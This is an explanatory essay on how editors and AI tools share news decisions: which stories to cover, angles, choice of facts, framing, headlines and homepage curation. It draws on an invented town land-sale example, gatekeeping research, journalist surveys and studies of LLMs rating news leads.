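# AI tools and human editors in news: who selects, frames and answers for a story

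## The decisions behind a news story and where AI tools enter

A news editor decides what a publication reports and how. Reporters bring in leads, press offices send announcements and news agencies file copy all day, but only a small part of this material can become stories. The editor chooses what to cover, agrees with the reporter on what the story is about, cuts and reorders the draft, approves the headline and the position on the page, and answers for the result if it is wrong or unfair. One person may do all of this in an afternoon in a small newsroom, while a story in a large one passes through a news desk, a specialist editor, copy editors and a homepage team.

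Since the public launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists have had a general-purpose tool that can produce usable text at any of these steps. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can write, summarise and rate text in response to instructions. A reporter can ask it to summarise a planning document, suggest ten angles for a story, write the story, or score fifty leads for newsworthiness, meaning how strongly each deserves coverage for a given audience. Some of these requests hand over far more of the editor's job than others.

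### An invented example: a town sells farmland for a data center

This example is invented, and none of its people, places or figures is real. The council of a small town, Eastmere, has voted to sell farmland to a developer, Halden Data. By noon the next day a reporter on the local paper has ten pieces of information:

1. The council voted 4–3 on Tuesday night to sell 212 acres of town-owned farmland for $9.5 million, so that Halden Data can build a data center there. (Video of the public meeting.)
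2. An appraiser whom the town hired last year valued the land at $2.5 million as farmland and $11.8 million as industrial land. (Appendix to the council's papers.)
3. Halden Data promises 60 permanent jobs and 900 during construction. (Company press release.)
4. The town's finance office expects $3.1 million a year in property tax, starting in the sixth year, when an exemption runs out. (Internal memo.)
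5. The center could draw 180 megawatts of electricity and, on the hottest days, 400,000 gallons of water. (The company's permit application.)
6. Two families lease the land, and one of them has farmed it since 1961. Both leases end in December. (Interview with one of the farmers.)
7. Of the 46 residents who spoke at the meeting, 39 opposed the sale. (The reporter's own count.)
8. The brother-in-law of a council member who voted yes owns the field next door. (An anonymous email, which the reporter then confirmed in county land records. The council member has not returned two calls.)
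9. Halden Data promised 80 jobs at a center that it opened three years ago in a neighbouring county, and it employs 31 people there now. (The company's filing with the state.)
10. A Facebook post with 4,000 shares says that household electricity bills will rise by 40%. (The reporter has found no source for the figure.)

### From lead to publication

The story starts as a line on a council agenda, and an editor first decides whether to cover it. This is news selection, the choice of which events or leads become stories. The editor weighs news values such as impact, conflict and timeliness against the reporter's time, since a reporter at a four-hour council meeting can't cover anything else. AI tools are already used at this stage. *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026) describes Scribe, a tool the *Philadelphia Inquirer* built to transcribe videos of public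 meetings. It lets reporters follow many municipalities and school districts at once, which gives the editor more leads, though the editor still chooses among them.

Email filtering is a less obvious way for AI to affect which stories editors select. Worsfold (2026), in *Journalism and AI*, reports that Charlie Beckett, who runs the JournalismAI project at the London School of Economics, listed it at a meeting among the tasks for which newsrooms now commonly use AI. The email about the brother-in-law came from an anonymous stranger, and a filter might bury such a message before any editor reads it.

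Once the paper commits to the story, the editor and reporter need an angle, which is the question the story will pursue. They might ask whether the town got a fair price, what happens to the families on the land, or whether a council member had a conflict of interest. A single article cannot pursue all of these properly. The angle largely determines whom the reporter interviews. A story about the price means talking to the appraiser and the finance office, while a story about the leases means talking to the families on the land. A poor choice of angle is hard to fix in editing because an editor cannot add an interview that never took place. An LLM can suggest angles and interview questions from the council's papers in seconds, but it can only work from material that someone gives it or that it can look up. In Eastmere, one of the better leads was in an inbox.

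The next decision is which facts to include. A 500-word report has room for perhaps six of the ten, and some are better supported than others. The vote is on video. The 60 jobs are a promise from a company with something to gain, and its record in the next county helps show how far to trust that promise. The Facebook figure may be nonsense, but it has been shared 4,000 times, so the editor might want the reporter to check it with the electricity company and, if it is wrong, correct it in print. The editor may also hold back the detail about the brother-in-law until the council member has had a fair chance to reply.

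A story then needs a frame, the selection and emphasis that favours one reading of an event. One story could report that Eastmere sold its land for nearly four times its value as farmland, and another that it sold the land for $2.3 million less than its value as industrial land. Both statements are true and rely on the same appraisal. A related choice is the theoretical lens, the kind of explanation (economic, legal, historical or institutional) a story gives for why something happened. A reporter might attribute the sale to a shortfall in the town's budget, or to rules that let a council sell without an auction.

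Then someone, often not the reporter, writes the headline, which is all that many readers will see. "Data center to bring 60 jobs to Eastmere" and "Split council sells farmland despite objections" could both run above the same article. Beckett mentioned headline testing as another common use of AI. In these tests, the website shows different headlines to different groups of readers and keeps the one that draws more clicks, so the editor only approves the candidates and accepts clicks as the measure.

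Next comes curation, in which editors decide which finished stories readers see, in what order and with what prominence. The sale might lead the homepage and go out as a phone alert, or it might sit below the football. The last decision, after publication, is whether to correct the story. Suppose the reporter had asked an LLM to summarise the permit application, and the summary changed 400,000 gallons on the hottest days to 400,000 gallons every day. The editor has to decide whether the error needs a published correction or only a tidied phrase, and the newspaper is answerable to readers for that decision whichever tool produced the sentence.

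In practice the order is looser. A late phone call can change the angle and send the reporter back to the documents.

### Gatekeeping research

Communication researchers call these choices gatekeeping. The metaphor comes from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who in the 1940s described items moving along channels where, at certain points, a rule or a person lets them through or keeps them out. White (1964), in *The "Gatekeeper"*, a reprint of a 1950 article, applied the idea to one wire editor at a morning newspaper in the American Midwest with a circulation of about 30,000. The editor, whom White called "Mr. Gates", chose national and international stories from the copy sent by three news agencies. During a week in February 1949, he used about a tenth of the copy he received and kept every dispatch he turned down. At one in the morning, after finishing his pages, he wrote his reason on each rejected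 dispatch.

White concluded that news selection is highly subjective, and some of the notes support him, such as "He's too Red" and "Don't care for suicides". But lack of space also mattered, accounting for 640 of the roughly 1,330 reasons White sorted, and such notes became more frequent as the evening went on and the pages filled. A dispatch with a good chance of the front page at half past seven might not be worth the remaining inches at eleven. The notes were also written from memory, some of them hours after the decision. When all three agencies sent a cardinal's complaint about the coverage of a trial, Mr. Gates rejected it three times and gave a slightly different reason each time.

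Later work moved attention away from the individual. In 1956 Walter Gieber studied the wire editors of 16 Wisconsin dailies and found that they were passive and made no truly critical examination of what the agencies sent them. Human selection has not always involved much judgement, which matters when people compare AI with human editors. Shoemaker and Vos's 2009 book on gatekeeping theory grouped the influences on news into five levels: the individual, work routines, the organisation, social institutions and the social system. According to a summary by AURA Lab, a group at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, a 2001 study by Shoemaker and colleagues found that routines predicted newspapers' selections better than reporters' personal traits did. If that holds for Eastmere, the deadline and the habit of sending someone to council meetings explain more of the coverage than the editor's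 taste. Wallace (2017) has since extended the theory beyond journalists to digital channels, where algorithms also control what reaches the public.

### Templates and language models

News organisations automated some stories well before LLMs. The Associated Press, the American news agency, began publishing automated reports on company earnings in 2014, and other publishers have used similar systems for sports results. These systems take a table of figures and fill in text that a person has already written. For example, the software might use the verb "beat" if profit per share exceeds the analysts' average forecast, or open with the fall if profit has dropped by more than a tenth since last year. A person decides in advance which numbers matter, what order they go in and how to word them, and the software applies those decisions to thousands of stories. Errors happen when the data are wrong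 or the rules miss a case, but someone can find the rule and change it. A template could not have produced the Eastmere story, because no one would have written a rule beforehand for a detail like the brother-in-law's field next door.

An LLM contains no rules of that kind. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model predicts well how a passage of text continues, and further training on rated answers trains it to follow instructions. The model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next fragment of a word, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. If an editor gives it the ten Eastmere facts and asks for a news story, it will return a competent one. Some fact will come first and others will be missing, though no person chose either. The editor can steer this with a more exact instruction ("open with the price, and leave out the Facebook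 post") or overrule it afterwards. An editor who asks only for a news story leaves selection, order and emphasis to patterns from the training. The story can also differ between attempts, and it may contain a detail that none of the ten facts supports.

### How many journalists use AI, and for which tasks

The most careful of the large surveys covers the UK. Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher (2025), in *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms*, surveyed 1,004 journalists between August and November 2024 for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. They first asked, "How frequently do you personally work with AI in your journalistic tasks?" In response, 36% said never and 34% said at least weekly. The researchers then listed 31 tasks and asked how often respondents worked with AI on each. This time, only 16% said they had never used AI on any of them, and 56% said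 they did so at least weekly. The researchers think the list jogged people's memories, which seems right, so any single figure for "journalists who use AI" depends heavily on the question.

The survey's definition of AI included rule-based automation, so its totals could include template systems. This adds little, because 94% of respondents never used AI to produce articles from data-driven templates. The response rate was also low, at 5.5% or somewhat higher according to the web edition, the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*. The sample is older and more male than the journalists counted in the census. Men in the survey used AI more than women, and older journalists used it less than younger ones, so the two biases shift measured AI use in opposite directions.

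Newer surveys find more use of AI, but their samples are less strictly defined. Cision's *2026 State of the Media Report* (2026) drew 1,899 responses from 19 markets in January and February 2026. Cision sells media contacts and monitoring to public relations firms, and its mailing list includes influencers and bloggers as well as journalists. The survey asked whether respondents had used generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year for any of a list of tasks, and 21% had not. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026), an article from Cision, compares this with 33% a year earlier. Some of that fall may be due to a change in who answered. More than a third of North American respondents reported no use, as did 30% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, against 11% in Asia-Pacific, so the overall figure could be 21% only if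 roughly half of the sample worked in Asia-Pacific. Still, non-use in North America alone fell from 49% to just over a third, so the trend is real. Use also rose in Australia, where Medianet's *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* reports that 54% of 803 journalists were using generative AI in January 2026, up from 37% in 2024.

The table lists language tasks, which change the form of material a journalist already has, above tasks that affect the story's content.

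| Task | Thurman and colleagues, UK, 2024: at least monthly | Cision, 19 markets, 2026: at all in the past year | Medianet, Australia, 2026: top uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 49% | 41% (with summarising interviews) | 46% |
| Translation | 33% | not listed | not listed |
| Grammar, copy-editing, proofreading | 30% | not listed | 39% |
| Research | 22% | 43% (with fact-checking) | 45% |
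| Ideas and angles | 16% | 48% (with interview questions and headlines) | not listed |
| Headlines and other parts of articles | 16% | counted under ideas | not listed |
| First drafts | 10% | 27% ("content creation") | not listed |

The UK column counts monthly use of AI for brainstorming, while Cision's counts anyone who tried it even once, and Cision's answer option combines angles with headlines and interview questions. The table therefore doesn't show that brainstorming tripled in little over a year. In the closest available comparison, 25% of the UK journalists had ever used AI to generate ideas, compared with 48% in Cision's survey. That gap probably reflects some growth as well as Cision's broader wording and different sample.

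Newsroom managers rank the uses of AI in a similar order to the UK journalists. Between 19 March and 24 April 2026, Lambertini and colleagues surveyed 448 newsrooms in 86 countries, mostly through editors and executives, about how far AI was "integrated into your daily production" for different tasks. For transcription and translation, 78% used it in some way. For most other work, including drafting and story ideas, the share was between 21% and 40%. Full automation was rare, at 10% for transcription and 4% or less for everything else. Using AI for language tasks is therefore common nearly everywhere. Only a minority of UK journalists used it for ideas, angles and headlines in 2024, but this is widespread in Cision's 2026 sample, though the surveys suggest that fewer journalists let AI write the article.

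Journalists seem to rely on AI least for finding stories. When Cision asked which resources respondents relied on most often for story ideas or leads, 10% named AI tools and 66% named material from public relations firms. Medianet found that 22% used AI as a source in 2025, up from 7% in 2023, though using it at all is a weaker test than relying on it most often. Most of Cision's respondents receive more than 50 pitches a week, and 72% consider a quarter or fewer of them relevant, which gives newsrooms a reason to want software to read the pitches first.

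All of these figures depend on what people are willing to report. In the UK survey, story research ranked fourth among the tasks for which journalists used AI themselves, but only eighth among the uses they saw at their main outlet. Thurman and colleagues suggest that some journalists may not feel comfortable telling coworkers about their use. An audit of US newspapers avoided this problem by testing the published text. AI use also rises with rank. Among UK journalists with the most managerial authority, 18% worked with AI daily, three times the share among those with limited editorial responsibility. The survey's researchers think this may be because some managers are responsible for promoting AI, and because newsroom rules such as the BBC's are more open to AI that informs editorial work than to AI that writes what the audience reads.

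## Choosing which stories to cover and where to place them

An editor with ten leads and time for two has to decide which matter most. Researchers have mostly studied that judgement by listing the properties that published stories share, which they call news values. In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed twelve factors that help an event become news, and tested some of them on four Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Eight are meant to apply in any culture. They favour events that fit the publication's rhythm, as a Tuesday-night vote fits a daily paper but the slow decline of a farming district does not. They also favour events that are large, easy to interpret, relevant to the audience, in line with what people expect, surprising within those limits, already in the news, or useful for balancing the day's mix.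 The other four depend more on culture, and favour events that involve a powerful country, a powerful person, an identifiable individual or something bad.

Galtung and Ruge thought these factors add up, so an event's strength on one could make up for its weakness on another. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill checked the twelve factors against three British national newspapers in 2001 and found many stories that fitted them poorly, such as celebrity items and light entertainment. They proposed ten values instead, including good news and the newspaper's own agenda. In 2017 they expanded the list to fifteen, adding values such as exclusivity, conflict, drama, strong pictures or video, and "shareability", meaning the chance that people will share the story on social media.

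These lists describe what newspapers print but don't specify how much each value should count. In Eastmere, the story of the brother-in-law's field involves conflict and a local official, while the sale of 212 acres is large and relevant to everyone in town, so two editors who accept the same fifteen values could still choose differently. The researchers also worked from published stories, so their lists provide less information about the leads editors turned down, which White collected from Mr. Gates.

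Editors judge newsworthiness once when they choose which leads to report (selection) and again when they decide where to place finished stories (curation). A story can do well at one stage and badly at the other. The Eastmere sale is worth covering because nobody else was at the meeting, but on a Saturday it may still belong below the football. Selection tools work from press releases, filings and alerts, which are often incomplete or written to persuade, while curation tools work from articles that a newsroom has already checked.

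### Rating leads with news values in a prompt

Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, tested whether an LLM can do the first sorting of leads. The Northwestern University team collected 63 trade-press articles on one narrow subject, how newsrooms use generative AI, and revised the model's prompt until the output came closer to their own judgements. The final prompt asked the model to find each use of AI that an article described and rate its newsworthiness from 1 to 5. A use scored higher if it bore on current issues, could affect many people, could cause controversy and would make sense to a general audience, with the last criterion counting double.

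Three of the researchers then read 20 of the articles and listed 75 uses of AI in them, and five OpenAI models read the same articles. The best model at this task, o3, found 72 of the 75 uses and reported seven that the researchers had not listed. Its precision (the share of its reported uses that were on the researchers' list) was 0.91, and its recall (the share of the 75 that it found) was 0.96. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.94. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, had an F1 score of only 0.76 because it missed 15 uses and reported 24 that the researchers had not listed.

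o3's F1 of 0.94 is a good result, but it measures how well the model recognised descriptions of newsrooms using AI, which is much easier than judging whether that use deserves a story. The test articles also came from the collection the team had used to tune the prompt, so the score might be lower on new articles.

The team also tested the models on a harder question, newsworthiness, by comparing each model's ratings with the average of the three researchers' ratings. The closest model, o4-mini, was within one point of that average 92% of the time, and the weakest, GPT-4.1, 72% of the time. But on a five-point scale, a guess of 3 is within one point of everything from 2 to 4. The published error figures imply that the researchers' average ratings had a standard deviation of only about 0.67 points, so a program that gave every lead the overall average would have had a root mean square error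 of about 0.67 points. The error for o4-mini was 0.90, and the other four models had higher errors. The models' ratings did have correlations of 0.23 to 0.52 with the human average, so a newsroom could use them to sort a list of leads, but it should not read much into a particular score.

The researchers also disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, where 0 means they agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. For pairs of the three researchers, kappa ranged from 0.034 to 0.290. These values somewhat overstate the disagreement, because standard kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as complete disagreement. Still, the researchers were colleagues who knew the subject well, and some pairs matched hardly more often than chance. Their average rating is therefore an unreliable standard, and three other researchers might have ranked the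 models differently.

The team then ran the system with o3 on live material for a week. It processed 89 articles from Google Alerts and found 274 uses of AI. One of the researchers, a reporter who covers this subject, rated a random sample of 20. The model came within one point of the reporter's rating 46.7% of the time, compared with 86% for o3 in the earlier test. The percentages fit 15 rated items, not 20, and four of the 20 were duplicates, which may explain most of the difference. If the model was within one point on 7 of 15 items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 70%. The earlier test also compared the model with the average of three people's ratings, which rarely reaches 1 or 5. One person's ratings often do, so they are harder to get close to. Some of the drop probably comes from this change and not from the live material.

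The pattern in the errors is more useful than the percentage. The model overrated vague items such as "AI-driven investigative tools", which might become a story if somebody did the reporting. It underrated items with a clear practical effect but less technical novelty. The reporter wanted named sources, concrete cases and details of when and where a newsroom had used the tool, but the prompt didn't tell the model to check for them. The classic lists of news values omit these criteria too. In Eastmere, a model with the same instructions might rate the promise of 900 construction jobs, which is big and easy to understand, above the company's filing about 31 employees in the next county, though the filing is the better lead for a reporter.

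The system still found three leads in the sample that were new to the reporter and that both the reporter and the model rated 4 or higher. A run took about 12 minutes and cost roughly 15 cents. At that price, a reporter who ignores most of the output can still benefit, provided that the model does not rate the good leads low. In this small sample, the model gave low ratings to half of the leads that the reporter rated 4 or higher.

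### Scoring finished stories for public value

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, has tried using LLMs to rate finished articles. Its project A European Perspective collects about two thousand stories a day from its members, far more than editors can read. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) compared editors with eight LLMs on 30 of these articles. The editors and models scored each article on four values: in-depth analysis, diversity (stories about under-reported communities), cross-border relevance, and "forward looking" (stories about constructive responses to widely shared problems).

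The scores came from a checklist of five conditions, each worth one point. For in-depth analysis, the conditions were verifiable facts, essential details, an expert voice, at least two named sources and broader insight. The checklist settles some editorial questions in advance. On diversity, a story gets a point each for focusing on an ethnic or linguistic minority, on a disadvantaged age group or a disability, and on a gender or sexual minority. The other two points are for personal testimony and for explaining the community's vulnerability. An excellent report about one Sami village could therefore get no more than three points unless it also focused on another of these groups, such as disabled people there. A story about the two Eastmere families losing their leases could get two. The models' guide also told them to exclude negative stories when rating the forward-looking value, whereas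 both Galtung and Ruge and Harcup and O'Neill list bad news as something that gets a story published. A homepage built on these scores would look quite different from most newspapers' front pages, as the broadcasters intended.

Of the 30 editors recruited, 27 took part, and many rated only some of the articles. They gave 293 zeros for diversity, 55% of all ratings on that value, which implies about 530 ratings per value, or 18 per article. Editors' scores differed widely. One editor's averages ranged from 0.18 for diversity to 1.89 for in-depth analysis, while another averaged 3.2 for diversity and 3.7 for cross-border relevance. Yet Mel and Noir report good reliability, with intraclass correlation coefficients of 0.94 for in-depth analysis, 0.89 for cross-border relevance, 0.79 for diversity and 0.75 for the forward-looking value.

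Both findings can be true because the ICC they used describes the average of a group. It can be written as

ICC = V / (V + D/k)

where V is how much the articles truly differ, D is how much editors disagree about the same article, and k is the number of editors whose scores go into the average. Suppose that D is three times V. One editor's scores then have a reliability of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, so most of the variation comes from the editor and not the article. The average of twelve such editors has a reliability of 1/(1 + 3/12), or 0.80, because their individual leanings largely cancel out. The same formula also works backwards. If Mel and Noir's coefficients came from ten editors each, a single editor's reliability would be about 0.62 for in-depth analysis and only 0.23 for the forward-looking value.

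This also explains why their editors seem to agree much better than the three researchers at Northwestern, since the ICC describes a panel while kappa compared individuals. The broadcasters' checklist probably helped as well, because it is easier to agree on whether an article names two sources than on whether it is newsworthy. Both studies suggest that one editor's rating poorly predicts another's, at least when the question is open-ended.

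For a homepage, the top-ranked articles matter most. Mel and Noir ranked the 30 articles by the editors' average scores and by each model's scores, then compared the top fives. They report a best overlap of 75%, which can't be right, because two lists of five can share three articles (60%) or four (80%) but nothing between. In their own list, the two best models each share four of the editors' top five. Five articles picked at random from the 30 would include 0.83 of the editors' top five on average, or about 17%. The table also gives the chance that a random list would do at least as well as each model, and a second measure, NDCG@5, which gives more credit for placing the editors' favourites near the top and has a maximum of 1.

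| Model | Articles shared with the editors' top five | Chance that a random list does as well | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 4 | 0.09% | 0.95 |
| Mistral NeMo | 4 | 0.09% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 2% | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 2% | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 2% | 0.81 |
| Command R+ | 2 | 18% | 0.82 |
| WizardLM-2 | 2 | 18% | 0.66 |
| Mistral Large | 2 | 18% | 0.51 |

The better models clearly picked up much of what the panel valued, but the order among the models means little. NeMo, a small model from the French company Mistral, picked twice as many of the editors' choices as Mistral Large, and one borderline article could change the results for several models. The models also made similar mistakes. Six of the eight put article 28 in their top five, although the editors did not, and only one chose the article that the editors ranked fifth. Averaging editors' judgments works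 because their leanings differ, but averaging several models will keep any leaning they share.

The table has no row for a single editor, which is the comparison a homepage team would need most. The editor on the evening shift works alone, and because individuals varied so much, a good model might match the panel's top five more closely than that editor would. Matching the panel also isn't enough, because none of the four values is timeliness, and a thoughtful article on drought can score the same on Thursday as on Monday. Mel and Noir plan to use the scores as a threshold and have editors choose from the articles above it. This kind of rating is better suited to that than to deciding what leads the page at six o'clock.

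The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well come closer to the human average. They would still be measured against that average, which depends largely on the choice of panel and checklist.

### What homepages record

Homepages offer a much larger record of editors' decisions than any panel. In *NewsHomepages*, Welsh, Kaz and colleagues (2025) used about 363,000 snapshots of more than 3,000 news sites that volunteers and researchers captured twice a day between 2019 and 2024. They treated a story's position and size as signs of how important the outlet thought it was. For 31 outlets, they trained small language models to predict, from the text of two neighbouring articles, which was more prominent.

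On *New York Times* pages, the best model predicted which article took up more space with an F1 of 0.93. When the researchers combined size with position, its F1 fell to 0.75. The higher score may overstate how well the model had learned the newspaper's priorities. The model was given the text as it appeared on the homepage, where larger items often have longer summaries, so it could do well partly by using length as a cue. At other outlets, F1 ranged from 0.81 for the Daily Climate to 0.18 for the technology site Ars Technica.

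Welsh and colleagues then had the models of nine outlets rank one another's articles. The models for the right-wing site Breitbart and the left-wing magazine *Mother Jones* were among those that agreed most closely, but this is weak evidence that the two outlets share news values. The Breitbart model had an F1 of only 0.23 on Breitbart's own pages, so its rankings are a poor guide to what Breitbart's editors would choose. The researchers acknowledge that they had no rankings by the editors to check against. Some parts of homepages also follow no consistent editorial order, and the models had no data on clicks, which can influence where a story goes.

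*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2023) reports a field experiment on a large German news site. Some visitors saw articles chosen by an editor, and others saw recommendations based on their own reading history, made by a conventional recommender rather than an LLM. The recommender drew more clicks than the editor when it had enough data about a reader. The editor did better with readers about whom the site had little data, and when news was breaking, because the recommender had no reading data on new events. Personal recommendations also narrowed the range of news that people read.

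Clicks are a useful measure for some questions, but a broadcaster that wants people to see stories about under-reported communities would not judge its front page by them. The European study used the editors' values as its measure and did not test whether readers would open the articles. A newsroom comparing its editors with software has to choose a measure first, and that choice can decide which looks better.

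### Outlets where software picks the stories

A few small publishers already leave these decisions to software. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) cites a database of AI projects in news that lists about 30 outlets built around AI agents, which are programs that use an LLM to carry out a series of steps by themselves. Not all of these outlets let the agents choose stories. At RuntimeWire, a US technology site, the founder Ryan Merket noticed a disclosure about OpenAI in a live conference transcript, decided that it was news and gave it to the agents, which published a story about six minutes later. At Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, the agents choose the stories under a published charter, without the publisher's advance approval.

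Alaska News, at AlaskaNews.com, is a test of both selection and curation at a larger scale. Its main agent, Walter, turns filings, announcements and transcripts of public meetings into articles. Marketplace's *Behind the screens* (2026) reports that the site has published thousands of articles since its launch earlier in the year, with about 20 very local items a day, such as a man's ticket for killing a moose out of season. Media Bias Fact Check's *Alaska News*, a profile on a site that rates news outlets, describes the publisher's policy: software checks every draft, editors hold some stories for review, and they edit or review nearly all the others, mostly after publication. In most cases, then, software decides to publish an article, and a person may improve or correct it afterward.

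The agent told Nat Herz, executive editor of the *Anchorage Press*, in an interview that it looks for signals such as votes, deadlines, spending, legal changes, conflict, named people and affected communities, and that people also send it tips. An LLM's account of its own workings is weak evidence of how it chooses stories, but this one fits the published stories. The list is close to Harcup and O'Neill's news values on conflict, size and relevance, but it omits surprise and exclusivity. An agent like this would have found the Eastmere vote within hours, and probably the water figure in the permit application. It would be less likely to look into why a council member voted yes, unless someone sent it a tip.

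This kind of selection is valuable where there would otherwise be no coverage. If no reporter attends a town's council meetings, the town gains something from an accurate account of what the council decided. But checking the published articles for slant, as Media Bias Fact Check did when it rated the site "least biased", can't show which meetings or agencies the system ignores, which depends on the sources its owners have connected.

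Curation looks weaker. On Monday 21 September 2026, the "Top story" on the Alaska News homepage was the arrest of a man on a drug warrant after a traffic stop in Nikiski. Below it was a $27 million plan to buy 16 flood-prone homes in Juneau, where the city assembly had not yet decided whether the homeowners or the city would pay a quarter of the cost. Further down was a federal grant of $110,693 for a medical coder in Kansas. By almost any list of news values, the buyout should lead, because it involves more money, more people and an open dispute over who pays. The arrest had been posted one hour earlier, the buyout two hours earlier and the grant three, so the site may have put the newest story first. The order gave little help to a reader who wanted to learn what mattered in Alaska that day, though one afternoon is a small sample and readers can choose to see news from their own area first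 or sort by popularity.

### How much of news judgment is scarcity

*Judgment Call* (Chua, 2026) uses the same site to argue that editors should reconsider what they mean by newsworthy. When Gina Chua ran the *Asian Wall Street Journal* in the 1990s and early 2000s, it had about 80 journalists and averaged 24 pages. Many promising ideas never became stories because nobody was free to report them, and others were shortened to fit the paper. Editors called the result news judgment, but much of it was a reasonable response to having few reporters and little space. Chua separates what to cover from what to show readers, and argues that software is loosening the limits on coverage. The automated stories need not be better than a reporter's, since in many cases there would otherwise be no story.

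White's study supports a good deal of this, since a little under half of Mr. Gates's reasons were about lack of space, and a website has no fixed number of pages. But some of his other reasons, such as personal dislikes, would apply at a newspaper of any size. Chua does not defend all such choices either, and notes how poorly the *New York Times* served LGBT readers in the 1970s and 1980s. More capacity might help with such blind spots if the people who set up the software think to point it at the communities that earlier editors ignored.

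Some reasons for leaving a story out have nothing to do with capacity. Redazione Zero could publish as many crime reports as it liked at almost no cost, but its charter bans crime and court reporting. An arrest report names someone whom no court has convicted, and it can stay in search results for years after prosecutors drop the case. A local editor with a half-empty page might still leave out a minor drug arrest to spare the person that harm. Alaska News made such an arrest its top story. Traditional lists of news values give reasons to publish and don't include the harm a story can do, so a prompt built only from them would omit it too.

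Herz also pointed out in his interview that the site has more articles than a sensible reader would want to go through. Chua's answer is that this will become a distribution problem, as AI agents collect niche stories and bring each one to the people who care about it. That would work well for the Juneau homeowners, but less well for a story whose importance depends on many people knowing it, such as a conflict of interest on the Eastmere council, because residents who never read about the council would not receive it. The German experiment supports this concern, since readers with personal recommendations saw a narrower range of news. Somebody still has to decide which few stories to show to everyone, and that gets harder as the number of stories grows.

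Reporting time also remains scarce even when writing takes almost no effort. Nicholas De Leon, a senior reporter at *Consumer Reports*, runs a local news site in Tucson in his spare time and uses software to transcribe public meetings and draft reports from them. The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They’re Trying to Build* (2026) describes how he looked into whether the retailer Costco was coming to the suburb of Oro Valley, which many local readers wanted to know. AI helped write the story, but De Leon contacted the town, the developer and the company himself. The town confirmed it was in talks, the developer was open to a big store, and Costco declined to comment.

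## Choosing the facts that go into a story

Reporters usually gather more facts than a story has room for. Which facts are relevant depends on the question the story answers and on what its readers already know. A fact belongs in the story if it helps readers understand that question or check a claim made by the reporter or someone in the story.

An editor can test whether a fact belongs in a story by taking it out and asking what the reader has lost. In a story about whether Eastmere got a fair price, readers without the appraisal couldn't tell whether $9.5 million is a good price for 212 acres. They would lose nothing if the editor cut 1961, the year one family started farming there, though that might be the most useful number in a story about the two families.

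Which facts are relevant also depends on what readers already know or wrongly believe. Most people in Eastmere know where the field is, but readers of a national site would need a sentence about the town. Correcting the Facebook figure can be relevant because some readers may believe it, even though the correction doesn't help explain the sale.

### Two accurate summaries of the Eastmere vote

Suppose the editor wants a short item for the morning newsletter, asks an LLM for two versions, and gets these:

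> **A.** Eastmere's council voted 4–3 on Tuesday to sell 212 acres of farmland to Halden Data for $9.5 million, nearly four times its appraised value as farmland. The company promises 60 permanent jobs at its data center and 900 during construction. The town expects $3.1 million a year in property tax, starting in the sixth year.

> **B.** Eastmere's council voted 4–3 on Tuesday to sell 212 acres of farmland to Halden Data for $9.5 million. Of the 46 residents who spoke, 39 opposed the sale. Two families lease the land until December. Halden promises 60 permanent jobs, but it promised 80 at a center in a neighboring county and employs 31 there.

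A fact-checker working from the reporter's list would pass both summaries. But readers of A can't judge the figure of 60 jobs, because the summary omits the company's record in the next county. Readers of B don't learn about the property tax, which would add up to the full sale price in just over three years. Either summary might answer a narrow question, but neither gives a resident enough to decide whether the sale was a good deal for the town.

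A missing fact is harder to catch than a false one. If a summary garbles the permit's water figure, anyone can catch the mistake by checking the sentence against the permit application. That check won't show that A leaves out the 31 employees, because A has no sentence about them to compare. To find the omission, the editor has to go back to the notes with the story's question in mind.

A story can also include all the right facts but give one of them the wrong weight. If a report opens with the 900 construction jobs and doesn't reach the 60 permanent ones until the eleventh paragraph, someone who reads only the headline and the opening will think the center is going to employ 900 people. Checking facts one at a time won't reveal this either, so the editor has to read the piece the way a hurried subscriber would.

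### Context and editorialising in AI assistants' answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest tests of how AI systems handle news, and it scored missing facts separately from false ones. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and each prompt asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on several criteria as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

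Two of the criteria concern the choice of facts. "Context" covered whether an answer gave a non-expert enough information and relevant viewpoints to be complete and not misleading. "Editorialisation" covered whether the assistant added words that implied a judgement missing from the source it cited. The table shows the share of answers with significant issues, and the lowest and highest shares among the 23 sets of ratings (the Finnish broadcaster Yle rated answers in two languages).

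| Significant issues with | All answers | Lowest set | Highest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Context | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Editorialisation | 6% | 2% | 15% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% |

The journalists found fewer problems of context than of accuracy, though this may be partly because a rater can overlook a missing fact more easily than a wrong one. Each set covered only about 120 answers, and chance alone would scatter 23 such samples between roughly 8% and 20% around an average of 14%. The actual range was 4% to 24%, so either the assistants did worse in some languages or some journalists were stricter about what an answer needed, and probably both. Editors who scored the same articles for public value disagreed a lot, and whether an answer has enough context is at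 least as open a question.

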